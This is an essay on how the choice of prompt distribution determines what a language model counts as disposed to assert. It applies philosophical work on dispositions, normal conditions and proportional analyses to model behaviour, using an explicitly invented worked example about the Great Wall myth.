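# Which Prompts Fix What a Language Model Is Disposed to Assert? Normal Conditions and the Choice of Prompt Distribution

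## What is a disposition to assert, and why does it depend on a choice of prompts?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people often ask them factual questions. We naturally report the answers as we would a person's views, saying that one model holds that a treaty dates from 1648 and another denies it. Such reports go beyond any single answer because they attribute to the model a disposition to assert, which is a tendency to present a claim as true in a given range of conditions.

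What a model asserts can depend on its prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers, including hidden instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. A model may assert a claim when someone asks about it plainly, but deny it when the question carries a false assumption, assigns a role or follows a long argument. Anyone who states what a model is disposed to assert therefore relies, usually tacitly, on a reference prompt distribution, which is a set of prompts that count and a weight for each. Four obvious candidates are the default chat format, many rewordings of one question, the conversations that real users have, and the worst prompts that a determined adversary can find. The same model can count as disposed to assert a claim under one of these distributions but not under another.

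### From a prompt to a reply

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. In notation adapted from *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), where x is the prompt and y is a reply consisting of the tokens z₁ to zₙ:

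Pr(y | x) = Pr(z₁ | x) × Pr(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × Pr(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. In this sense, a model is a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability for every possible reply.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so researchers estimate the probabilities by repetition. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, fix the prompt and the sampling settings, run the model many times in fresh sessions, and count the replies. They group replies by meaning before counting, because "No, it isn't visible" and "you couldn't see it" mean the same thing. They did the grouping by hand and warn that it adds uncertainty. The method can also miss rare replies, since a reply with a probability of 0.02 will be absent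 from a batch of 50 runs more than a third of the time.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and web pages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the pre-trained model to an author who can write many characters. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. On this account, chatbot users mainly deal with the Assistant character, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

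The model still receives the dialogue as a single string of text. A chat template uses fixed markers to put the conversation into the text format on which developers trained the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that share a base model but use different markers. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator, often comes before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps place one at the start of every conversation, but updates to it do not apply to the API, through which programmers call the model from their own software. So a user who types a question into the app and a researcher who sends the same words through the API may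 well be giving the model different prompts.

### Asserting, quoting and acting

A language model can produce a declarative sentence without asserting it. When it writes a villain's speech, translates a slogan or reads back a document, it does not put the claims in that text forward as true.

Philosophers mark this boundary with a puzzle that goes back to G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. The oddness disappears when a pupil reads the first half off a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked language models whether the speaker made sense in each situation. Reading aloud raised the models' acceptance of such sentences by 53 percentage points on average when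 the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For a harmless control sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting from reading aloud. This is weaker evidence about the models' own replies than about how they judge another speaker, since their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about Moore's puzzle.

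Whether a model can assert anything is in dispute. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that it cannot. He holds that assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do at their best, which takes a cooperative speaker, and that a cooperative speaker has a kind of respect for the listener's aims. If models had that respect, people would owe them respect in return. He holds that people do not, and concludes that models do not respect their listeners' aims. His opponents point out that a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker informs travellers just as well as an employee's. They can call what the computer does "quasi-assertion" if "assertion" implies too much.

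We can measure how often a model asserts something without settling this dispute. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, define "endorsement" as output that presents a proposition as true, without assuming human-like intentions or knowledge. That sense of "assert" is sufficient for the measurement. Almotahari himself allows that one might use the word for a wider range of declarative speech than the kind that interests him.

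Role-play is the hard case in practice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, start with the example of a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, says the Sun orbits the Earth. They gave models historical characters to play and used truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and separate true statements from false ones. Prompt instructions alone made the models adopt the character every time but barely changed their internal representation of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the result fits the ordinary judgement that the assertions belong to Aristotle, the character, rather than to the model.

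Others make much the same distinction. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, applies Anthropic's term "performative assertions" to playing devil's advocate or a character. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. An agent playing a werewolf may claim to be a villager, and this false claim is not a failure of honesty because the game permits deception.

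*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) attributes to Ruyant the stronger view that everything a chatbot produces is make-believe, and that its outputs are props in a game. But Ruyant limits the claim to systems that do not train on direct input from the world, and he grants that people turn generated text into news, programs and scientific prose. The original distinction would also remain under this view, because the game in which the Assistant answers a question would still differ from the game in which it plays Aristotle.

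### The fragile glass

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. The glass may sit in a cupboard for a century and never break, and it is fragile all the same. Its fragility concerns what it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates two parts of any disposition: the stimulus condition, here a blow, and the manifestation, here breaking. The simple conditional analysis joins them:

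An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.

Three kinds of counterexample have made trouble for it, and each has a name that recurs in the literature.

A fink adds or removes a disposition at the moment of testing. For example, a dead electrical wire might be connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the analysis counts it as live even though it is dead.

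A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. For example, a glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, so according to the analysis it is not disposed to break when struck. But most people would say that the glass is as fragile as before, and its fragility is the reason for packing it.

A mimic produces the outward sign of a disposition that the object lacks. David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who, whenever he hears a styrofoam dish being struck, rushes over and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, so the conditional analysis wrongly counts it as disposed to break.

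We can imagine similar cases for a language model. An operator's system prompt that forbids all talk of astronomy would work like packing material, because the model would decline a question that it would otherwise answer. An instruction to agree with whatever the user says next would work like the Hater of Styrofoam, because the model would say "yes, that's right" to claims that it has no general tendency to assert. A fink is harder to match. A test question that contains the correct answer comes close, because the model gains a tendency to give the answer just as the tester asks for it. But the model's internal settings stay the same, and one could equally class the case as a mimic.

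A language model differs from the glass because its question, instructions, role and any pressure from the user all arrive in one stretch of text, whereas the blow and the packing material are separate objects. Anyone who calls one part of that text the stimulus and another part interference has already decided which prompts are the proper test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conventional names for dispositions, such as "fragile", which leave the stimulus unstated, from canonical ones, such as "disposed to break in response to being struck", which state it. "Disposed to assert that the Earth is round" names a manifestation but no stimulus, so it hides the choice of prompts. Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the simple analysis, but these still require a stimulus condition.

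### Belief and belief*

On one family of theories, dispositions to assert are part of what belief is, so a poor choice of prompts is more than a flaw in measurement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe dispositionalism as the view that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. "Narrow" versions mention only behaviour and thought, while "wide" versions add conscious experience. Representationalism, a rival view, locates belief in the believer's internal make-up, so answers to prompts are evidence about a state that exists independently of them. For a dispositionalist there is no further state to find, so the question of which circumstances count is partly a question about what the belief consists in.

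Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends a broad dispositional account of belief. On this account, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. These dispositions hold only if all else is equal, so keeping quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair does not count against the belief.

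Because nobody knows whether AI systems have conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, for the behavioural pattern alone together with whatever thinking can be defined in terms of behaviour. A language model believes* a claim if it meets roughly five conditions:

- It consistently outputs the claim, or something equivalent, when someone asks directly.
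- It frequently outputs the claim where the claim bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely outputs the claim's negation or professes ignorance of it.
- It commonly draws the obvious consequences when they matter to the text ahead.
- The whole pattern stays fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim arrives.

The words "consistently", "frequently", "rarely", "commonly" and "stable" have a definite meaning only relative to a set of occasions. A model that rarely denies a claim when schoolchildren ask about it may often deny it to people who argue back, and the definition does not specify whose questions count. Schwitzgebel intends some looseness here and allows for in-between cases of belief.

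His own examples show that much can also depend on the model. In March 2025 he found that ChatGPT 4.5 wavered over whether waffles are better than eggs, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself within one answer about which element lies two places to the right of manganese. He concluded that models at the time did not generally meet the conditions, except on common knowledge such as the capital of France. That general conclusion is now dated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that early models were too incoherent for attributions of belief to be of much use, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for such attributions to predict their behavior well. The tests covered single-shot decision problems, so they don't show how coherent the models remain in a long conversation.

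### The assertion rate

The dependence on prompts becomes explicit in a formula. Let p be a claim and D a reference prompt distribution, which gives each prompt x a weight D(x), with the weights adding up to 1. The assertion rate for p under D is the average, over prompts drawn from D, of the probability that the model asserts p:

Assertion rate(p, D) = Σ D(x) × Pr(model asserts p | x), summed over all prompts x

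The probability on the right belongs to the model, together with its sampling settings. The weights belong to whoever chose D.

People have claimed since at least 1938 that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) states that it "certainly isn't", and cites Alan Bean of Apollo 12, who reported that no man-made object is visible at that distance. Let p be the correct claim that the Wall is not visible from the Moon, and suppose a model asserts p with the following probabilities. All figures in this example are invented.

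| Kind of prompt | Probability that the model asserts p |
|---|---|
| A: neutral question in the default format | 0.98 |
| B: rewordings of the question | 0.94 |
| C: the user assumes the myth | 0.60 |
| D: the user disputes the answer | 0.50 |
| E: the worst prompt found | 0.02 |

Suppose also that a model counts as disposed to assert a claim when its assertion rate is at least 0.9. The four candidate distributions then give these results:

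| Reference distribution | Weights | Assertion rate | Disposed to assert p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default format | 100% A | 0.98 | Yes |
| Rewordings | 10% A, 90% B | 0.944 | Yes |
| User traffic | 20% A, 40% B, 30% C, 10% D | 0.802 | No |
| Worst case | 100% E | 0.02 | No |

The traffic figure, for instance, is 0.196 + 0.376 + 0.180 + 0.050. Two people could agree on every probability in the first table and still disagree about what the model is disposed to assert, because they assume different prompt distributions.

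Whether the model counts as having the disposition also depends on the threshold. The rewordings fail at 0.95, and the user traffic just passes at 0.8. At a rate of 0.802, the model does not necessarily assert the myth in the remaining 19.8% of cases, since some of those replies may be refusals or expressions of doubt. The same average could also come from a model that is inconsistent on every prompt or from one that is reliable on most prompts and almost always fails on a few.

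Prompts that ask for fiction need a separate rule. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts ask for a story in which an astronaut admires the Wall from the Moon, and that the rest are the mixture of rewordings above. An analyst who counts the story prompts as non-assertions gets 0.850, which is below the threshold, while one who leaves them out gets 0.944. Leaving them out seems better, because a request for a story doesn't call for asserting p, but this is also a decision about which prompts belong in D.

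The traffic figure can also change while the model stays the same. If the myth faded, so that 5% of users assumed it, 5% disputed the answer, 20% asked the neutral question and 70% asked a reworded version, the rate would rise to 0.909 and the verdict would become yes. Garcia-Lorite and Merino take the distribution of replies under a baseline prompt as their reference, and measure how far replies shift under close rewordings, plausible user interactions and stress scenarios. They note that their measures would work with any other reference. The arithmetic works with any distribution, so the reasons for preferring one have to come from elsewhere.

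## How do philosophers decide which conditions count?

Philosophers had to choose test conditions for glasses and poisons long before anyone had to choose them for language models. Their simplest proposal is to call the troublesome cases abnormal and leave them out. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, states it as follows before arguing against it:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if, in normal conditions, it would M if C were the case.

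The added words seem to deal with finks, masks and mimics all together, since few people would call a Hater of Styrofoam within earshot a normal condition. They also fit ordinary speech. When someone swallows poison but takes the antidote in time, we might say that the poison didn't kill them but normally would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally hold that words such as "fragile" contain an unstated clause of this sort, often called *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal".

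Applied to language models, the proposal would be that a model is disposed to assert that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon if it would do so in reply to a normal prompt that raises the question. Whether a model has this disposition then depends on which prompts count as normal.

### The vacuity objection

"Normal" cannot just mean "usual". Kroll quotes Michael Fara's example of a tired person who is disposed to fall asleep but lies awake because of street noise. Masks like this, which keep a disposition from showing, are common. People pack their most delicate glass so carefully that a blow may usually land on the packing. If normal conditions were the usual ones, that glass would not be fragile.

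If we instead define normal conditions as those without any interference, we can't list everything that would interfere. Turyn, crediting Stephen Mumford, notes in *On dispositional masks* that infinitely many things can mask a disposition. If we replace the list with a general description, and call conditions normal when nothing keeps the glass from breaking, the analysis becomes vacuous. It amounts to saying that the glass would break if struck, unless it didn't break, which is true of any object, including an anvil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to C. B. Martin, Alexander Bird and Fara, among others.

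Martin asked what "other things being equal" holds equal. Lewis (1997) reports his point in *Finkish Dispositions*. We will want to answer that it is the dispositional character of the glass, but then we have used dispositions to define dispositions. Fara considered what is normal relative to a particular disposition. For a glass's disposition to break when struck, the normal situations are those in which it would break if struck. The analysis then reduces to the claim that the glass would break if struck in situations where it would break if struck. Kroll suspects that speakers do have this relative sense in mind, because they would probably explain why a poison would normally kill by saying that it is disposed to kill.

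Hauska (2008), in *Dispositions and normal conditions*, questions the usefulness of appealing to normal conditions. The appeal presupposes that we can already specifically describe the factors that interfere. If we can describe the antidote and the packing material, we can exclude them by name and don't need the word "normal". If we can't, we don't know which conditions the word picks out.

The same thing can happen with prompts. An analyst might believe that a model is disposed to deny the myth about the Wall, then find that it asserts the myth when users take it for granted. The analyst could call those prompts distorting, because they change the answer, and drop them. A colleague who believes that the model is disposed to assert the myth could drop the neutral questions for the same reason, and no reply from the model could prove either of them wrong.

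Hauska's point suggests checking whether someone could apply any such exclusion to a list of prompts without seeing the replies. They could exclude questions that presuppose an answer, but they would need the replies to tell which prompts mislead the model. An exclusion that passes this check isn't empty, though it may still be a bad choice.

### Three replies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. H. Mellor and Jesse Steinberg hold that the risk of vacuity is harmless. A cook who says that milk boils over if left on the heat, other things being equal, has said something true and useful without listing the exceptions. This causes little trouble for glasses, because hardly anyone disagrees about which of them are fragile. But people do disagree about which prompts belong in a test of a language model. An "other things being equal" clause will not settle that disagreement,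 because both sides can accept it while keeping their own lists of prompts.

As Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) describe Sungho Choi's view in *Dispositions and Powers*, the conditions that count are the "ordinary" ones, and what is ordinary depends on the people who possess the dispositional concept. They object that this arguably makes the conditions depend too much on those people's minds. Still, people seem to share some assumptions about ordinary cases, and Schlosser describes some of them in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. When we call a glass fragile, we assume that the blow will act on the glass only in the way that leads to breaking, and will not also set off a separate process that removes the fragility or prevents the breakage. We can assume this without thinking of exceptions, such as a sorcerer intervening.

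A similar assumption about questions would be that asking one does not also supply the answer. "How wide does the Great Wall look from the Moon?" violates this assumption because it suggests that the wall is visible from there, which is a myth. This gives a reason to leave out loaded questions that does not depend on how the model replies. The reason is of limited use, though, because most wordings hint slightly at an answer. Chatbot users also probably have little shared sense of what an ordinary prompt is. People have handled glass for thousands of years, whereas many chatbot users have never heard of a system prompt.

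Friend and Kimpton-Nye also report an objection of Fara's that applies to both "normal" and "ordinary" conditions: something may happen under ordinary conditions because it was going to happen anyway. Gabriele Contessa's example is a mug of coffee that would cool down if someone said "Abracadabra" over it. Similarly, a chatbot that ends every reply by stating that it can make mistakes will assert this when someone asks about the Great Wall. The prompt is ordinary, but the chatbot doesn't make the assertion because of the question. Friend and Kimpton-Nye prefer to add a second conditional, that without the stimulus there would be no manifestation. For a model, this means comparing how often it asserts a claim when the question comes up and when it doesn't.

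### Settling disagreements

Philip Pettit, in *A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions* (1999), explains normal conditions by what people do when their judgements conflict. Suppose a scarf looks red to one person and brown to another, or red at noon and brown under a street lamp. People usually assume that something has affected one of the judgements, and they look for the cause, such as the lamp's yellow light. If ignoring judgements made under yellow light leads to agreement across many observers and occasions, people keep ignoring them. Normal conditions are those free of the factors that this practice leads people to discount. Pettit means the account to cover ideal conditions too, which we can think of as those free of everything that people would discount if they carried the practice far enough.

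This account escapes vacuity, at least in form, because people can notice a disagreement and look for its source without knowing whether the scarf is red or having any idea of normal conditions. What they find may surprise them. The practice also supplies the specific descriptions that Hauska asks for, one factor at a time. The standard of agreement is a weaker point, since a village could also reach agreement by ignoring everyone who sees brown. To rule this out, people must be able to identify the factor independently of the verdict they want to reject.

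Researchers could treat a model's replies to different prompts like one person's judgements at different times. Suppose the model denies the myth when the question is neutral and repeats it when the user presupposes it. Researchers might find that, on hundreds of unrelated topics, presuppositions make the model more likely to agree with whatever the user assumes, true or false. That would be a reason to discount its replies to prompts that presuppose an answer, and the reason would not depend on its replies about the Wall.

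But Pettit wants the conditions in which people's responses show what is really red, whereas we want to know what a model tends to assert, right or wrong. A model that repeats a myth however the question is worded has a disposition to assert a falsehood, and we should not choose the conditions to make its answer correct. The model also takes no part in deciding which of its replies to discount. People decide that, and they may have different reasons for asking.

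Appealing to ideal conditions creates a further problem if nothing limits what counts as ideal. Mumford proposed a clause about ideal conditions to exclude masks. According to Turyn's summary, Manley and Wasserman object in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that everything would then be disposed to do whatever it could possibly do. Even a sheet of paper would break if dropped in conditions ideal for its breaking. Likewise, for almost any claim, some prompt is probably ideally suited to making a model assert it.

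### Writing the conditions into the disposition

Lewis divides the problem in two. One question is what it takes for an object to be disposed to give a certain response to a certain stimulus. The other is which stimulus and response belong to a concept such as "poison" or "fragile". He answers the first with a reformed conditional analysis, which runs as follows with some simplification:

An object x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.

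An intrinsic property belongs to the thing itself, regardless of its surroundings. For a glass, B would be some feature of its molecular structure. The words "keep B" deal with finks. A glass that a sorcerer would toughen at the moment of impact still counts as fragile, because it would break if it kept its present structure. The word "cause" rules out irrelevant properties such as colour. In the full version, B must also be everything the object itself contributes to the effect. Otherwise a glass with half the required structure, which would acquire the other half on impact, would already count as fragile.

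In a language model, the obvious candidate for B is the weights, the numbers set by training. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, so requiring the model to keep B doesn't rule out any prompts. The weights and a neutral question together cause the model to deny the myth, while the same weights and a hostile prompt cause it to assert the myth. On Lewis's analysis, the model has both dispositions, one for each stimulus. His answer to the first question therefore doesn't settle which prompts count, and that choice depends on the answer to the second.

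Here Lewis advises writing the conditions into the disposition, so that a poison is something disposed to cause death if ingested without its antidote. Others would define it as something disposed to cause death if ingested, and call the antidote a mask. Lewis suspects that the two sides may differ only in how they describe the same facts. Either way, the correction concerns the word "poison" and not dispositions in general.

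The response may need the same treatment. Lewis thinks that fragility involves breaking by a certain direct and standard process, which is why we hesitate to call the styrofoam dish fragile. Lethality has no such requirement, since we readily call HIV lethal even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. If a chatbot searches the web, finds NASA's page about the Wall and repeats what it reads, does this show that the model is disposed to deny the myth? That depends on whether "disposed to assert" is more like "fragile" or more like "lethal", and ordinary usage may not settle which.

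The usual complaint is that the list of conditions never ends. Friend and Kimpton-Nye point out that a vase can survive a blow because it is in bubble wrap, because the blow is incredibly slow, or because it takes place in a vat of honey. Nobody learns the word "fragile" by memorising such a list. Turyn adds that if the laws of nature allow chance, even a complete description of the circumstances may not guarantee the result.

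Prompts are unusual because we can describe them completely. A prompt is a finite text, so we can write all of it into the disposition: this model, given exactly this text and these sampling settings, asserts the claim with a probability of 0.98. Randomness in the output isn't a problem either, since the disposition includes the probability. But this gives us a separate disposition for every prompt, and someone who asks whether the model is disposed to deny the myth isn't asking about any particular prompt.

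### Achilles' heels and proportions

Manley and Wasserman argue that no single conditional can define a disposition, however carefully we state its conditions. Vetter sets out their reasoning in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* Suppose that "fragile" meant "disposed to break when dropped on Earth from one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness". Now imagine a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot, which breaks if it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If the definition happened to specify that fall, the block would count as fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass that breaks in every sort of fall except one would not count as fragile if the definition happened to specify that exception.

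A single conditional also leaves no room for degrees. It is either true or false of an object, although one glass can be more fragile than another. Manley and Wasserman therefore propose a proportional analysis:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is a specific way for the stimulus condition to come about, such as a drop from a given height onto a given floor. What proportion of C-cases is suitable depends partly on context. Cases with packing material or sorcerers still count, but enough other cases outweigh them. The concrete block breaks in very few C-cases and the crystal glass in very many.

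This is close to the assertion rate with its threshold. It also explains why we can't conclude that a model is disposed to assert a myth just because one strange string of text makes it do so, or that it is disposed to deny the myth just because it gives one good reply.

Whether an object qualifies as fragile can depend on how cases are counted. Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. If a kind of fall counts only when the object would definitely break in it, none counts, and the object is not fragile at all. Vetter considers fixing this by counting the kinds of fall in which the object would probably break, but she prefers to count individual cases, each with its own outcome, which requires one threshold instead of two.

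With prompts, the two methods can give opposite results on the same figures. In the invented user traffic from the Great Wall example, counting individual replies gave a rate of 0.802, and the model failed. If we assume that the model is equally likely to deny the myth on all prompts of one kind, we can instead count a prompt as a success whenever that probability is above 0.50. Only the disputes fall short, at exactly 0.50, so 90% of the prompts succeed and the model passes. A report that a model "usually" gives an answer should therefore specify whether "usually" refers to replies or prompts.

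Kroll gives a counterexample to the proportional analysis. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, so engineers give it a heatsink and fans. Anyone able to build such a processor would also be able to cool it, so it overheats in only a tiny proportion of cases, actual or possible. Yet it is surely disposed to overheat. One could object that the heatsink removes the disposition, but Kroll replies that this confuses the processor, which is still disposed to overheat, with the computer, which isn't.

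That distinction also applies to language models. A company may always release a model with a system prompt that keeps it off some subject. The product, the model together with its system prompt, is then not disposed to make claims about that subject. The model itself may still be disposed to make them, but we can't tell from how often it does so in real conversations. To find out, we would have to include prompts that the company never uses.

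Friend and Kimpton-Nye make a similar point about vases. If the law required protective casing around every Ming vase, the vases might break less often than kitchen tumblers despite being more fragile. They allow that a more diverse set of cases, including some without the law, might help, but we must then decide how much those without the law count. Manley and Wasserman suggest that some cases may count more than others, but Kroll cites Troy Cross's reply that it is hard to see how a weighted proportion improves on an appeal to normal conditions.

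### Dispositions without a stimulus

In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter drops the stimulus condition. She sees no single trigger to put into a definition, because a talkative person may talk in any situation, and fragile things break when people drop, squeeze or sing at them. On her view, a disposition consists in what the object can do. To be fragile is to be able to break easily, and an object breaks more easily if it breaks in more of the relevant cases. These cases hold the object's constitution fixed and vary its surroundings as widely as possible.

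The required proportion of cases can be quite small. Even a champagne glass stays whole in most cases, because it is just standing on a shelf. Vetter requires a fragile object to break in a few cases, but a breakable object only has to break in one, so a steel bridge is breakable without being fragile.

For a model, this would mean holding the weights fixed and varying the entire prompt, including prompts unrelated to the claim. Few models would mention the Great Wall when someone asks for a pancake recipe, so the proportion of prompts that elicit that claim would be very low, and we would have to compare it with the proportions for other claims. The approach suits claims that a model volunteers, such as a warning to consult a doctor. It also separates two questions that people easily confuse. The first is whether any prompt can make the model assert a falsehood, which is something like asking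 whether an object is breakable. The second is what the model will tell most people, which takes much more than one case to establish.

Vetter doubts that ordinary language will settle what "disposed to" requires. She searched a corpus of 425 million words of American English and found only 341 occurrences of the phrase, 115 of which she discarded as irrelevant. The rest showed no special link with conditionals. She concludes that the philosophers' formula "disposed to … if …" is largely a technical term. If so, we cannot find the right prompts by asking what "disposed to assert" means in everyday speech.

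### Why the proportions need a measure

Both proportional accounts face a mathematical objection. There are infinitely many possible cases, and a proportion of an infinite set is undefined until we choose a way to measure the set. Counting the cases doesn't give us the proportion. We can pair every whole number with an even number (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on), so in this sense there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even ones seem to be only half of them. In the same way, there may be exactly as many cases in which a glass breaks as cases in which it survives, however fragile it is.

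Sometimes there is a natural measure. Vetter quotes Manley and Wasserman's example of a line that runs from 1 metre to 100 metres. The stretch from 1 to 2 contains as many points as the rest, but we can compare lengths instead of numbers of points. Yet the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose a glass survives any fall from between 1 and 2 metres and breaks in any fall from between 2 and 100. If every metre counts equally, it breaks in about 99% of cases. If every doubling of the height counts equally, it breaks in about 85%. Both are reasonable ways to spread out the heights, and nothing about the glass gives us a reason to prefer one.

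Manley and Wasserman mention the Liouville measure, which physicists use to assign volumes to sets of physical states, but Vetter reports that they remain doubtful. She prefers to replace the infinite set with a finite sample of circumstances that is as varied as possible. In her example, Ann always loses her temper when someone shouts at her, and only then, while Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, stare or politely ask her to wait. Even if they get angry in about the same proportion of cases, we would call Betty more irascible because her anger arises in more kinds of situation. By the same reasoning, a model that occasionally repeats a myth under every kind of prompt would be more disposed to assert it than one that always repeats it under only one kind, even if their assertion rates were equal.

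The problem of infinity does not arise for language models. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a limit on prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. We could weight them equally and calculate an exact proportion.

A uniform count would measure how the model responds to noise and almost nothing about what it says when people ask it questions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, strings of just ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 tokens would continue the text sensibly at each of the ten places. Then 10³⁰ strings are sensible, or one in 10²⁰. A machine that drew a million strings a second at random would need about three million years, on average, to find one.

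Giving every possible prompt equal weight would leave practically no weight for short questions. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000, so prompts of the maximum length outnumber all the shorter ones together by almost 100,000 to one. The weighting would also depend on how the developer divided text into tokens, which has no obvious bearing on what the model is disposed to assert.

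Vetter's varied sample does not avoid the difficulty, because we have to say which differences between prompts count as variety. If any difference between tokens counts, the most varied sample will again be mostly gibberish. If we want variety of topic, tone, language or kind of user, we have already decided what matters. Either way, somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice is arbitrary in the way the proportional analysis was supposed to prevent "normal conditions" from being. The arbitrariness is more manageable in this form, though, because other people can inspect the weights, change them and recalculate the result.

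A pre-trained model already assigns a probability to every string of tokens, so we could weight each prompt by its probability. Gibberish would then count for very little. But the weights would reflect the training data rather than what people ask a chatbot, and another pre-trained model would give different weights. To justify weighting prompts this way, we would need a reason to think that a model's history helps determine which prompts count, as Ruth Millikan thinks history helps determine biological functions.

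## Can a model's training history settle which conditions are normal?

A person who sees a fox through fog may take it for a dog. Philosophers of mental content (what thoughts are about) have trouble explaining why this is a mistake. On causal theories, a state of the person's brain is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox has now caused it too, so perhaps it was about "dogs, or foxes in fog" all along, and the person made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because one can always add an awkward cause to the content with an "or".

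A theory can count the fox case as a mistake only if it treats some occasions as the ones that fix what the state is about. Choosing prompts for a language model is similar, since we want some replies to show what the model is disposed to assert and others to count as products of the circumstances. In one family of theories, the occasions that fix what a state is about are past ones, when the state did whatever explains why it still exists. Language models have a history of this kind in their training.

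### Good light

Dennis Stampe appealed to normal conditions in 1977, calling them "fidelity conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the idea with a tree stump. Twelve rings mean the tree lived for twelve years only if the weather was normal, because a tree may not grow a ring in a terrible year. Similarly, a brain state would be about whatever causes it in normal conditions. These would include good light, a short distance and a clear view, but not fog or hallucinogens.

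In one of his 1984 objections, Jerry Fodor considers a state that, in good light, only dogs cause. Its content could be "dog" or "dog in good light", and the causes alone don't favour either. The same doubt arises for a model that denies the myth about the Great Wall whenever the question is neutral. We could credit it with a disposition to deny the myth, or only with a disposition to deny it when the question is neutral.

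Fodor then grants that the state means "dog" in good light, and asks why it should still mean "dog" when the light is bad. Someone could say that its meaning changes with the light, so that in fog it means "dog or fox". On that view, nobody would ever mistake a fox for a dog. Likewise, someone could say that a model has one answer for neutral questions and another for leading ones, and that neither distorts the other.

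Defining good conditions as those in which people can tell dogs from foxes is circular, because it uses the meaning of the state to pick out the conditions that were supposed to explain that meaning. This problem is related to the vacuity objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of circularity as the recurring problem for causal theories. It matters less for our purpose than for Stampe's, because we already know what the sentence "The Wall is not visible from the Moon" means. We still have to work out which of a model's replies reveal its disposition.

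Another approach is to consider function. The height of a thermometer's mercury column depends on both the temperature and the pressure of the air, so the same column could serve as a pressure gauge. Which of the two it measures depends on its function, not on anything in the glass or the mercury.

### What hoverflies are for

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Ruth Millikan bases a mechanism's functions on its history. Its proper functions are, roughly, the effects of earlier mechanisms of the same kind that explain why such mechanisms still exist. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after anything of roughly the right apparent size, including pebbles, distant birds and female hoverflies. The mechanism behind this behaviour spread through the species because it sometimes brought males and females together. Catching females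 is therefore one of its proper functions and chasing birds is not, even though the fly is just as disposed to chase birds.

In Millikan's terms, a Normal explanation (often capitalized to mark the technical sense) is an account of how the mechanism worked in most of its past successes. Normal conditions are the ones this explanation has to mention. For the hoverfly, they include working eyes and a female of the usual size flying at the usual speed. If a gust of wind spins the fly round to face the right way, he ends up on course by accident.

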